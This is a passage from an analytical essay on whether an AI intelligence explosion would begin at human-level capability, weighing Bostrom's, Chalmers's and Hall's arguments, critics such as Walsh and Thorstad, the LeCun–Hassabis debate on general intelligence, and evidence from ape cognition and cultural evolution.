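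Improvement also has to feed back into the work that produced it. *Superintelligence 6* illustrates this with Google. Suppose Google's employees spend 0.5 per cent of their working time searching, and Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use. This saves them 0.05 per cent of their time, so the next improvement arrives very slightly sooner. Even instant searches would save them only 0.5 per cent. But if Google's products supported everything its employees did, making all of them 10 per cent better might make the employees nearly 10 per cent more productive. Most technologies help their makers only a little, as the search engine does, while AI that can do AI research is closer to a product that supports all of its makers' work.

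In Bostrom's model, the rate of improvement equals optimisation power, the effort going into making the system smarter, divided by recalcitrance, the effort needed for each unit of gain. In one version, capability *I* doubles every 18 months before the crossover, so growth is exponential and d*I*/d*t* is proportional to *I*. Because effort is constant during this period, recalcitrance must be proportional to 1/*I*. After the crossover the system supplies the effort, which grows in proportion to *I*, so d*I*/d*t* is proportional to *I*² and growth is hyperbolic, with *r* in Ord's equation rising from 1 to 2.

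Thorstad objects that Bostrom misreads the history of Moore's law, on which the 18-month doubling is based. Research effort was not constant, since each doubling needed about eighteen times as much in 2014 as in 1971. This correction is fair, but it weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad suggests. Doubling every two years would have multiplied transistor counts by about three million over that period, so recalcitrance in Bostrom's sense, effort per unit of gain, still fell more than 150,000-fold. Growth after the crossover would therefore still be hyperbolic.

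Thorstad also makes a more serious point. Transistor counts rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. It would be even stranger to say that they became 33 million times better at designing computers, but Bostrom's equation requires the system's design effort to grow with whatever *I* measures.

### Chalmers's argument, step by step

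Chalmers set out the case for an intelligence explosion more carefully than Good had, so that anyone who rejects it has to say which step fails. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is:

1. AI will arrive.
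2. Once AI has arrived, AI+ will follow.
3. Once AI+ has arrived, AI++ will follow.
4. So AI++ will arrive.

Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the next two. He makes all three conditional on the absence of "defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

The step from AI to AI+ relies on an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Some ways of making intelligence are not extendible. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain, has a similar problem, because a perfect simulation is only as intelligent as the original. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution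 look more promising, since people can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm. Chalmers thinks that AI will come from an extendible method or will soon help people to find one.

In Chalmers's argument, an explosion begins with the step from AI+ to AI++, when machines become the designers. The earlier step, from AI that equals an average human to AI+, involves no self-improvement, because human engineers improve the AI the way they improve other products.

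Chalmers's argument starts with AI₁, the first AI+, which is more intelligent than its creator, AI₀, by an amount δ. He assumes that if one system is at least δ more intelligent than another, it can design something at least δ more intelligent than anything the other can design. Since AI₀ designed AI₁, AI₁ can design an AI₂ that is at least δ more intelligent than AI₁ itself. The same reasoning takes AI₂ to AI₃, and enough steps of this size lead to AI++.

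The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. It would be enough for the thesis to hold within one family of designs, for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

The human level appears in this reasoning only as the level AI₀ happens to have. Chalmers notes that the path could in principle start with a system far less intelligent than humans, if it could design something better than itself. He considers humans the clearest example of designers with that ability and is unsure whether less intelligent systems could have it.

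### How much the proportionality thesis has to carry

Suppose a human designer has an intelligence of 1 on an agreed scale. The table compares three series of machines. In the first, every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before. In the second, which follows an example from Chalmers, each percentage gain is half the previous one. In the third, the gains are 10 per cent divided by 1, 2, 3 and so on.

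| Generation | 10%, 10%, 10%, … | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, … | 10%, 5%, 3.3%, … |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.21 | 1.56 |
| 100 | 13,781 | 1.21 | 1.67 |

With constant gains, machines pass 100 times the human level in the 49th generation, which is Chalmers's example of what superintelligence might require. With halving gains, every generation is better than the last, but none gets more than about 21 per cent above the human designer. Yampolskiy replies to Walsh that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. The gains in the last column follow that pattern, and intelligence has no ceiling, but it takes about 620 generations to double and some 60 billion billion to reach 100 times the human level.

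So even if every machine designs one better than itself, the percentage gains still have to hold up over dozens of generations. Early results would be a poor guide to whether they will, because the columns hardly differ after two generations. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap for recursive self-improvement, notes that when current systems get better at improving AI over a few generations, this doesn't show that the acceleration will last.

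The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases can reach a limit. In a reply to critics, also called *The Singularity*, Chalmers answers that his definitions rule this out, because each machine must be at least δ more intelligent than its predecessor. That is correct, but it leaves open whether such machines will exist. Chalmers agrees that the prospects for a full explosion may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was a little disappointed that none of his commentators focused on it.

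The table also measures progress in generations rather than years. The hundredfold machine would arrive after half a century if each generation took a year, but within a year if each took a week. Chalmers reaches a fast explosion only by also assuming that machines beyond the human level will run on much faster hardware than brains.

### Is a clever machine a good AI researcher?

Walsh argues that doing a task differs from getting better at it. He calls this the "meta-intelligence" argument and considers it one of the strongest against a singularity. A system may learn to understand text or prove mathematical identities without being able to improve its own learning algorithm. By 2016 deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition and computer vision, but people, not the better speech recognisers, had improved deep learning itself, and they had found it difficult. Walsh thinks humans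 have the same trouble, since they find it much easier to get better at one task than at learning in general.

Walsh directs this objection at Chalmers's remark that "soon after we will be able to improve the learning algorithm". But "we" refers to people, and the remark is about the step from AI to AI+, which doesn't require the machine to improve anything. The objection is more relevant to the next step, where machines do the designing.

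Yampolskiy answers that a superintelligent system is by definition better than humans in all domains, including AI research. The same reply works at the human level if "human-level" means equal to the best humans at everything. But it works only because the definition already includes the disputed skill, so it doesn't apply to a machine that is as good as humans at most things. It also doesn't establish that there are large improvements left to find, which is why Yampolskiy concedes that this objection is probably Walsh's strongest.

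Walsh's examples are also out of date. Ord notes that AI systems now help to write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. Doing a task is still different from improving at it, but machines are acquiring the second skill, which speech recognisers lacked.

The comparison with humans is also weaker than it looks. People can't rewrite their own brains, but an AI researcher, human or machine, doesn't have to do that to build a better system. When another critic argued that designing a superhuman system requires complete self-knowledge, Chalmers replied that machine learning and artificial evolution could reach intelligence by a route quite unlike the human one. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, argues that recursive self-improvement does depend on a system's capacity to refer to itself. If so, the threshold would be the point where a system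 gains that capacity, whether or not that happens at human level.

Thorstad questions the evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers supports the thesis with the example of Turing, whose design abilities were not much greater than an average person's. Turing's abilities led to a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one moment near the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Sceptics can accept that small differences between designers mattered a great deal then and still expect the returns to design ability to shrink later.

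Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of switching between intelligence and design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing, but they did not design computers. Applying the example to design ability alone doesn't help, because Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything, and his achievements suggest that his own design ability was far above average rather than slightly above it.

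Thorstad is right to reject the Turing example. It shows that one person can have an enormous effect on a new field, but to support the thesis we would need evidence that better designers produce machines that are themselves better designers. Rejecting the example doesn't refute the thesis, however. Thorstad is also arguing mainly against a more ambitious claim than a tipping point, namely that growth will continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad allows that falling research productivity may not be a severe obstacle to going "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

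### When the trigger is skill at AI research

Chalmers anticipates the objection that intelligence may not be a single thing, or may not be what makes a good designer. He restates the argument in terms of two abilities, without mentioning general intelligence. The first, *G*, is self-amplifying, which means that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with more of it. The second, *H*, is an ability people care about that increases when *G* does. For example, *G* could be programming ability and *H* could be some kind of scientific reasoning.

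Walsh's distinction and Thorstad's charge of switching terms count against general intelligence as the trigger, but not against a version of the argument like Patel's, which starts with machines that already match the best human AI researchers.

Thorstad's point about a single early moment still applies when the argument is about research skill instead of intelligence. A machine might equal today's best researchers and design a successor 10 per cent better at research, but that successor might then design one only 5 per cent better than itself. The argument still needs the proportionality thesis, which is no easier to establish for research skill than for intelligence.

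The narrower trigger also makes the conclusion less certain. Programming ability might grow explosively without machines getting much better at settling wars or solving social problems. Chalmers thinks design ability is more likely to go along with the ability to create systems that are good at such things, even if the designer is bad at them itself. That is plausible for abilities that designers can test easily, but less so for those that take years of experience in the world to judge.

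A teacher in the audience at a talk in Berkeley gave Chalmers a parody that tests Good's argument. In the parody, we teach someone to surpass all existing teachers. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so this "superteacher" could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers doubts that ordinary training can produce a superteacher, or that a teacher who is 10 per cent better produces pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching.

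The parody challenges the view that explosive improvement only requires the designers and the products to be the same kind of thing. Human teachers have trained other teachers for thousands of years, but teaching has not improved explosively. Part of the reason is that each new teacher takes decades to produce and nobody can copy the best one, which would not be true of AI researchers made of software. The rest may be that a pupil's brain limits what even a superb teacher can achieve. Machines can have larger and different "brains" in each generation, but whether that keeps the gains from shrinking depends on how hard AI research becomes, and matching human designers doesn't determine that.

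## Did human intelligence itself cross a threshold?

A tipping point at the human level would be more plausible if human minds had already crossed a threshold that no other animal has reached. Some writers think they have, because human thought is universal, meaning that a person could in principle work out anything that any other mind could. Others argue from evolution that a fairly modest change to an ape's brain produced a species that has walked on the Moon, so a modest change to a machine might have an equally large effect.

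### What the Church–Turing thesis is about

In 1936 Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, one square at a time, following a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine by reading a description of it from the tape. The Church–Turing thesis, which Yampolskiy used to argue against Walsh, is that a universal Turing machine can carry out every "effective" method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, an effective method is a finite set of exact instructions that, if followed without error, produces the result in a finite number of steps. A person can follow the instructions with only paper and pencil, and needs no insight or ingenuity.

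Long division is an effective method, meaning that a person can do it by following written instructions that require no ingenuity. Nobody has written such instructions for thinking of a better learning algorithm.

The thesis therefore covers only what people can do by rote, which takes little intelligence. It applies to a patient ten-year-old who can follow the rules as much as to Turing, so it can't explain why a machine that matches AI researchers would be important.

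Yampolskiy also weakens this appeal himself when he answers Walsh's point about the fast-thinking dog. He writes that a dog's neural network is very similar to ours, and that a dog might learn to play decent chess with thousands of years of training. He compares the dog to an old Intel 286 processor, which is too slow for live speech recognition until someone speeds it up. If dogs lack only speed and training, nothing special happens at the human level.

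### Very simple machines are universal

A very simple machine can be universal in Turing's sense. In 1962 Marvin Minsky found a universal machine with seven states and four symbols, so its rule table has at most 28 entries. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (Neary and Woods, 2011) describes one with two states and four symbols, although its tape must already be filled with a repeating pattern. Rule 110, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1, is also universal when it starts with a similar pattern. Each cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours, so a table of eight lines defines the whole system.

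Nobody would call Rule 110 intelligent. If an intelligent program exists, Rule 110 could run it, but the intelligence would come from the program.

A universal machine can also be very slow. For decades the smallest ones seemed to need exponentially more time than the machines they imitated. A calculation of a million steps might then have taken 2^1,000,000 steps, a number with about 300,000 digits. Neary and Woods showed that the slowdown is much smaller. Minsky's machine, for example, needs at most about *t*⁴ × (log *t*)² steps to imitate *t* steps, ignoring constant factors. For a million steps, that limit is still about 4 × 10²⁶ steps, which would take some 13 billion years at a billion steps a second, almost the age of the universe.

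So two machines can be Turing-equivalent even though only one of them is useful. A theory of why human minds are special needs a stricter kind of universality than Turing's.

### Hall's universal level of mind

In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) proposes a threshold that concerns learning. He asks whether there is a level of capability "at which a program can improve itself without limit", and calls this level universality. This is nearly the same as a tipping point, except that the definition doesn't include speed. Hall distinguishes universality from the ability to build a mind as good as one's own. If people built an AI exactly as capable as a person, that AI could build another like itself, and so on forever, without any of them getting better.

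Hall gives three arguments that no such level exists. First, crows, dolphins and chimpanzees all learn, but each species has a clear ceiling. Humans may have one too, since we learn fast as children and then settle into a fairly static understanding of the world. Second, programmers spent half a century trying to write programs that improve themselves, most famously Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, and every one eventually stopped improving. Some AI researchers came to call the hope of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". Third, a learner needs a strong inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others, to learn quickly from little evidence. That bias restricts what it can learn, so any learner fast enough to be useful will have limited scope.

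On the other side, Hall points out that evolution faced the same problem as AM. Every new structure enlarges the number of possibilities to search, so evolution should have got stuck at single cells, but it didn't. People can't picture four-dimensional objects, yet mathematicians learn to reason about them, and it gets easier with practice. Then there is the contrast with our relatives. There are so few chimpanzees left that human births could replace their number in about eight hours. Neanderthals had brains about 10 per cent bigger than ours, but their technology hardly changed for 100,000 years. Hall concludes that our ancestors "crossed some mental watershed". (He admits that his source on Neanderthals was already out of date.)

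Hall is most convinced by an argument about the scientific community. Individual scientists forget things, die and get stuck in their ways, but others replace them and overturn their theories, and there is no apparent upper bound on what science can learn. If people can build a machine equal to a person, they can build a community of them. Hall concludes from this that universality is possible.

That inference is too hasty, because we would also see a few centuries of steady progress if science were approaching a distant ceiling. Scientists' instruments, methods and stock of knowledge have also improved since Newton's time, while their brains have stayed much the same. The analogy is more useful if the community studies its own members' design, as machines doing AI research would, but the scientific record is not direct evidence about that kind of community.

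Hall suspects that the average person is just below the universal level. He estimates that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140, and matches this to the roughly 1 per cent of people who become scientists or engineers, though only about 0.4 per cent score above 140 on the usual scale. A sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might "simply get a lot of work done", while one at 140 or 200 might take off. Hall therefore puts the threshold inside the human range, but says machines would need to reach the level of research scientists and form a community before self-improvement could become unlimited. He expected this to slow any takeoff. He also expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, which has turned out to be a poor guess.

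### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that every normal human being is already universal. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he reserves the word "thinking" for processes that create explanations. He argues that all thinking is computation and that any universal computer can emulate any other, so human brains can think anything that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) can. They are limited only by speed and memory, and he thinks technology can make up for both.

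Some ideas may be impossible for us to understand, however much memory we have. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that aliens might understand something beyond quantum mechanics that we can no more grasp than apes can grasp quantum mechanics. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with Patel, Deutsch answers that any piece of brain needed for such ideas would itself be a computer that exchanges signals with the rest of the brain. An artificial device could compute the same signals, so a person fitted with it would have the missing ability.

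This requires the principle that a universal computer can simulate any physical system, including a brain, which goes beyond the Church–Turing thesis. Deutsch proposed a version of this principle in 1985, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a completely different claim from Turing's. It may well be true, but it is a claim about physics, and it is still an open question whether nature contains processes that no Turing machine can compute.

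Patel pressed Deutsch on ordinary differences between people, asking whether American adults at the lowest level of literacy could have come up with the theory of quantum computing. In a national survey, more than a fifth of adults were at that level and couldn't do things like total a bank deposit slip. Deutsch thinks they could have in principle, because he attributes their difficulties to "software", meaning their culture, knowledge and interests. Patel replied that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQs, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that parents might treat such twins alike because of some trait that nobody has identified. It's hard to see what evidence would count against this explanation.

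Limited memory is another difficulty. A commenter in an online discussion, *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, objected that only a machine with infinite memory is universal, so the amount of memory humans have limits the kinds of things they can understand. Deutsch would give people more memory. But then the person is universal only in combination with the equipment, as Togelius pointed out with his filing cabinets.

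Suppose that Deutsch is right anyway. He uses universality to reassure people that machines can never be as far above us as we are above insects. Hall likewise expects that machines will differ from us only in quantity and that we'll be able to learn whatever they discover. On this view, an AGI is one more person, and its arrival shouldn't start anything that the arrival of another clever person wouldn't.

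The same premise supports the opposite conclusion. If the last qualitative barrier is at our level, then a machine that has passed it needs only more speed, memory and copies, all of which money can buy. Hall calculated that a program with human abilities, running at a thousand times human speed, could read a book in a second, take a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks. Deutsch replies that the same technology will speed up human thought. Patel doubts that brains can be expanded so easily, and Patel has the stronger argument. A program runs faster as soon as someone moves it to a faster computer, but nobody knows how to make a brain run even twice as fast. Until somebody does, a difference in speed alone could be enormous.

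### LeCun and Hassabis on whether humans are general

In December 2025, two of the best-known people in AI argued publicly about whether human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). He thinks people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that humans are highly specialised and only feel general. For example, he said "we suck" at chess because we don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

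Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But The Decoder quotes him as saying that the architecture of a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and AI foundation models are both approximate Turing machines. He also thought LeCun had drawn the wrong lesson from chess. He found it amazing that humans had invented chess at all, along with science and 747s, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

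LeCun and three co-authors replied two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They grant that brains are approximately Turing-complete but say this misses the point, because people with finite time, memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. We call Magnus Carlsen good at chess because other people are so bad at it, even though a program that plays far better than he does is not particularly difficult to write. Togelius adds that we also overrate ourselves because we live in places built for minds like ours. You can order a coffee or rent a car at almost any airport in the world, for example, only because people built airports that way.

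There are 2^1024 (a 309-digit number) different rules for turning the answers to ten yes-or-no questions into a single yes or no. No brain could learn more than a tiny fraction of them, but neither could any computer. Nothing finite is completely general, so this limit doesn't show that humans are less general than machines could be.

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method beats all others on every possible problem. The AI researcher François Chollet had used it in a 2017 essay against an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that we face only some of the possible problems, because our world is full of regularities, and that some learners can pick up many more of these regularities than others.

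He illustrates this with rules for predicting a coin. One rule always gives heads a 73 per cent chance, which is ideal for one particular coin and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession instead learns from experience. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives the next flip a probability of heads of

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives the next flip a 151/227 chance of heads, or about 67 per cent. The rule can learn the bias of any coin, but if the sequence is heads, tails, tails, over and over, it settles on a one-third chance of heads. A person soon spots the pattern and predicts every flip. Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that no real computer can carry out, would eventually learn any pattern that a short program can produce. So humans are more general than Laplace's rule and less general than Solomonoff induction.

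I think this is the most sensible way to settle the disagreement, because LeCun is right that humans are not fully general and Hassabis is right that they are unusually general.

Generality in this sense comes in degrees, with no obvious jump at the human level. The nature of AI research determines which side's example matters more for self-improvement. If AI research resembles playing chess, machines may go far beyond the best humans as soon as they can do it at all. But a machine would need the human ability that impressed Hassabis if the research is more like inventing chess.

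### How different are we from apes?

The argument from universality is theoretical, but researchers can also gather evidence by counting neurons and testing apes. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a method of dissolving brain tissue into a uniform liquid and counting the cell nuclei in a sample. In 2009 she, Frederico Azevedo and colleagues reported that the brains of four men contained an average of 86 billion neurons, about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex. That total is roughly what one would expect for a primate brain of human size. She estimates that chimpanzees have about 28 billion neurons, a third as many.

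A large primate brain holds unusually many neurons for its size. Larger rodent brains have larger neurons, so a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms. But humans share this advantage with other primates, and some animals have more neurons than we do. An African elephant has about 257 billion, although fewer than 6 billion are in its cortex. A 2014 study by Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice as many as a human has there. Neuron counts therefore show that the human brain is not an anomaly among primates, but they don't explain why only humans have built a civilisation.

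In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On tests about the physical world, such as following a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing a tool, the children and chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent right and the orangutans about 59 per cent. On social tests, such as learning a solution by watching someone or working out what a person was trying to do, the children got about 74 per cent right and both kinds of ape about 35 per cent.

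Critics point out that humans ran the tests, so the apes had to read the intentions of another species while the children did not. This could explain part of the social gap, but not why toddlers did no better than chimpanzees on the physical tests. At least at that age, humans don't seem to have a large all-round advantage, and their main advantage is in learning from others.

Psychologists disagree about what sets adult humans apart from other animals. In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued that the difference is one of kind, because only humans reason about relations between relations, independently of how things look. In a typical test, an animal sees a set of identical pictures and must choose another set of identical pictures over a set of different ones. Baboons and pigeons can learn this with sixteen pictures in each set, but do much worse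 with two. Penn and his co-authors think the animals are responding to how varied a display looks, which can be measured as entropy. Sixteen different pictures have an entropy of log₂ 16 = 4 bits, two different pictures have 1 bit, and identical pictures have none. An animal that understood "same" and "different" should find the small sets just as easy.

Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi argued in 2024 that human intelligence differs from that of other animals because human brains can hold and process more information. In their view, this greater capacity improves memory, learning and reasoning in general, without any special new mechanism. In an earlier experiment, they and their colleagues found that monkeys could learn to arrange brackets in a nested pattern, a skill many people had considered uniquely human, although the monkeys needed more training than children did.

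Deutsch made the unusual claim to Patel that someone could probably transfer a human mind into an ape's brain by rewiring the brain neuron by neuron, since people never use all their memory at once. If he is right, apes have the capacity for a human mind but lack the program, whereas Cantlon and Piantadosi's view implies that the program would not fit. For AI, a difference in kind would mean that a larger machine could still lack something essential, while a difference in capacity would make more computing power a plausible way to cross the gap. Neither kind of difference would show that there is a sharp threshold between ape and human intelligence.

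### A threshold in culture

The human advantage may lie in how people learn from one another. Many animals have traditions, such as the different tools that chimpanzee groups use, but human knowledge builds up over generations. Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland modelled this in 2012. In their simulations, a group invents new traits, combines or modifies old ones, and loses those that it fails to pass on. Culture accumulated only when individuals copied each other accurately enough. A small increase in accuracy could make a large difference, while the rate of new inventions mattered much less.

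A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose each tradition has a chance *p* of surviving into the next generation. Suppose also that in each generation people invent one tradition from scratch, and create one more for every 20 existing traditions by improving or combining them. A group with *n* traditions now will have (*p* + 0.05) × *n* + 1 in the next generation.

| Chance that a tradition survives, *p* | Number of traditions in the long run |
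|---|---|
| 0.50 | about 2 |
| 0.90 | 20 |
| 0.94 | 100 |
| 0.96 | grows without limit |

No individual changes dramatically between 0.94 and 0.96, but the group's knowledge goes from being fixed to growing without end. This works the same way as Turing's atomic pile, with generations of people in place of trains of thought.

But growth just above the threshold is slow. At 0.96 it approaches 1 per cent per generation, so the number of traditions doubles about every 70 generations, or nearly two thousand years. That fits the archaeological record better than an explosion does. Deutsch stresses that our ancestors were making clothes and campfires with knowledge that wasn't in their genes before modern humans existed, and then made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years. People in a typical generation saw no innovation, so he infers that its benefits can't have driven the evolution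 of the brain, and that the benefits of preserving what the group already knew did.

Deutsch attributes the long standstill to societies that suppressed every new idea in their children. This is speculative, because archaeology can't directly show how prehistoric children were raised, and small, scattered populations that kept losing skills could have produced the same record. He calls our ancestors "the only known case of thought starting up anywhere in the universe", and it was followed by "no immediate explosion of innovation". Whatever the cause of the delay, anyone who cites human evolution in favour of an intelligence explosion has to account for it.

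### From apes to machines

In his 2015 talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom argued for a jump by comparing the physicist Edward Witten with Kanzi, a bonobo who learned about 200 symbols. Witten's brain is somewhat larger and perhaps has a few improvements in its wiring. Bostrom argued that these relatively minor changes took us from broken branches to intercontinental missiles, so further changes to the "substrate of thinking" could have enormous consequences.

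In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky compares the gap between humans and chimpanzees to the gap between centuries, though he thinks it is much larger. Someone in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner couldn't recognise it as a way to cool a house, because they wouldn't know how a gas's temperature depends on its pressure. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he also argued that evolution made hominids steadily cleverer without needing vastly bigger brains or more and more time for each step, so the returns to improving a mind don't seem to shrink quickly around our level.

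The air conditioner is an awkward example for this argument, because people in 1517 had the same brains as we do and lacked air conditioners only because they had less accumulated knowledge. Some of the gap between humans and chimpanzees must also come from accumulated knowledge, since a human who grew up alone in a forest would not invent missiles either.

Deutsch, by contrast, argues in *Creative blocks* that since humans have the crucial ability and apes don't, the information for how to achieve it must be in the relatively few differences between their DNA. Those differences are few only relative to the whole genome, since there are about 35 million single-letter changes, most of which probably do nothing. More importantly, even a small amount of information can take a very long time to find, and evolution needed millions of years to find this.

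The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the best-known reply in *Takeoff speeds*, in 2018. He argued that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing, not for technology, science or culture. Humans are better than chimpanzees at surviving and reproducing, but not spectacularly so. An ability that has not been optimised for may still have easy improvements available, so a small change can produce a large jump. AI developers, by contrast, constantly optimise for usefulness. Before anyone builds a machine that is extremely good at research, someone will probably have built one that is slightly worse but still very valuable.

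The change Christiano predicted would still be fast by everyday standards. He expected the world economy to double within four years before it first doubled within one. His reply removes the main reason to expect machines to repeat the jump that separates us from apes, but it doesn't rule out every threshold. Even when developers aim directly at an ability, a system may be nearly useless until it is reliable enough to work alone.

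The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the subject with Yudkowsky in 2008, thinks humans stood out mainly because they could share what they learned. Even with this ability, growth was slow at first. In *Economics of the Singularity*, from the same year, he estimated that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years before farming and every 900 years after it, while the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. Both accelerations, with farming and then industry, came long after modern human brains had evolved.

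If Hanson is right, machines have already had much of the benefit of this threshold without needing to reach the human level first, because they learn from what humans have written. But machines could also share knowledge better than people do, since a copy of a program contains everything the original learned. In the calculation above, perfect copying raises growth from 1 to 5 per cent per generation, so the stock of knowledge doubles in about 14 generations instead of 70. Shorter generations would matter even more. If each took a month instead of 25 years, 14 generations would last just over a year. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, and they assume that new ideas stay as easy to find as before.

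### The first species over the bar

Whatever the intelligence threshold for civilisation was, we should expect to be only slightly above it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". Evolution raises intelligence over millions of years, while a civilisation can go from the first farms to computers in about 10,000. The first species to reach that threshold will therefore build its civilisation before it has time to evolve much further.

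This answers part of the argument well that a threshold within the narrow range of human intelligence would be a coincidence. The argument fails for the threshold of civilisation because of an observation selection effect. That threshold determined when humans could start asking the question, and a species below it doesn't write about it.

Humans may be further above the threshold than Bostrom suggests, though. Anatomically modern humans lived for about 300,000 years before farming. Then, after the last ice age, several groups began farming independently within a few thousand years of each other. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that the earlier climate was too dry, too unstable and too low in carbon dioxide for agriculture. If so, humans may have been intelligent enough to farm long before the climate allowed it.

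The larger problem is that the threshold for starting a civilisation is different from the threshold for self-improvement. Humans crossed the first without improving their brains. Each generation inherited more knowledge and better tools, but had the same kind of brain. Hall counts the absence of runaway self-improvement in humans as evidence against a universal level of mind. A machine would cross the second threshold only if the minds it helped to design were better at designing minds.

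Bostrom's reasoning doesn't establish how high that second bar is. It could be lower than the first for a machine that is good at programming and little else, because the machine can rely on the civilisation humans have already built. It could also be far higher, if designing minds is much harder than farming and metalwork. In that case, a species only just clever enough to start a civilisation might not be clever enough to build a machine that clears it.

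## Are humans intelligent enough to build a machine that starts an explosion?

Walsh's charge of circular reasoning is based on doubt about whether humans could build a machine that starts an explosion. He says the argument that the human level is special because only humans can design new intelligence "supposes its conclusion".

Walsh questions whether people can build a machine more intelligent than themselves, and whether such a machine could set off runaway growth. Suppose human researchers score 100 on a made-up scale of design ability, and each new machine covers 60 per cent of the distance between its designer and 150. Humans build a machine at 130, which builds one at 142, which builds one at about 147, and the series never passes 150. Suppose also that any designer above 200 can build something 10 per cent better than itself. An intelligence explosion is then possible, but it never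 happens, even though humans can build superhuman machines, because none of those machines or their successors can reach 200.

"Circular" is too strong a word for most versions of the argument. Someone who defines the starting machine as whatever would set off an explosion, and then assumes that humans can build it, has assumed nearly everything they wanted to prove. But someone else might give evidence that humans can build a superhuman machine, then argue separately that this machine could design a better one. Neither claim presupposes the conclusion, though Walsh is right that both need support.

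Whether people can build something more intelligent than themselves also affects where the tipping point could be. A machine that exactly equals human designers can design only what they can. If people can't do it, a human-level machine can't either, unless greater speed or more copies make up the difference. If they can, human-level design ability is enough for at least one step of self-improvement.

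### Can a brain understand a brain?

According to an old joke, if the human brain were simple enough for us to understand, "we would be so simple that we couldn't". In *Modern Adage*, O'Toole (2016) traced it to a 1977 book by George Edgin Pugh, who credited his father, the physicist Emerson Pugh, and dated the remark to around 1938. Others have credited the biologist Lyall Watson, but the earliest evidence for that is from 1980.

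The joke assumes that a mind must be more complex than anything it understands. This is surely true if understanding a brain means keeping every detail of it in mind at once, but engineers rarely understand things that way. Teams can build an airliner even though nobody knows how every part works, because each person understands one part and how it connects to the others. The instructions for making something can also be much shorter than a description of the finished product. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which would fit into 750 megabytes. That is far too little to list the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, so growth and learning must supply the rest.

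Yampolskiy points out that human programmers already have access to their own source code, their DNA, but don't understand how it produces their intelligence, and upbringing complicates the matter further. He therefore allows that the tipping point may lie above the human level. Geneticists can now read DNA, but they still don't know how it produces intelligence. A 2022 study of about three million people linked nearly 4,000 genetic variants to how long people stay in education. Most of the variants have tiny effects, and nobody could use the list to design a better brain.

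Today's AI systems are in a similar position, since their abilities depend on billions of learned numbers that neither they nor their makers can read directly. But AI is much easier to experiment on. Researchers can change a training method, see the result within hours or weeks, and discard what fails. A change to human DNA would take about twenty years to test, and trying it on a child would raise ethical problems.

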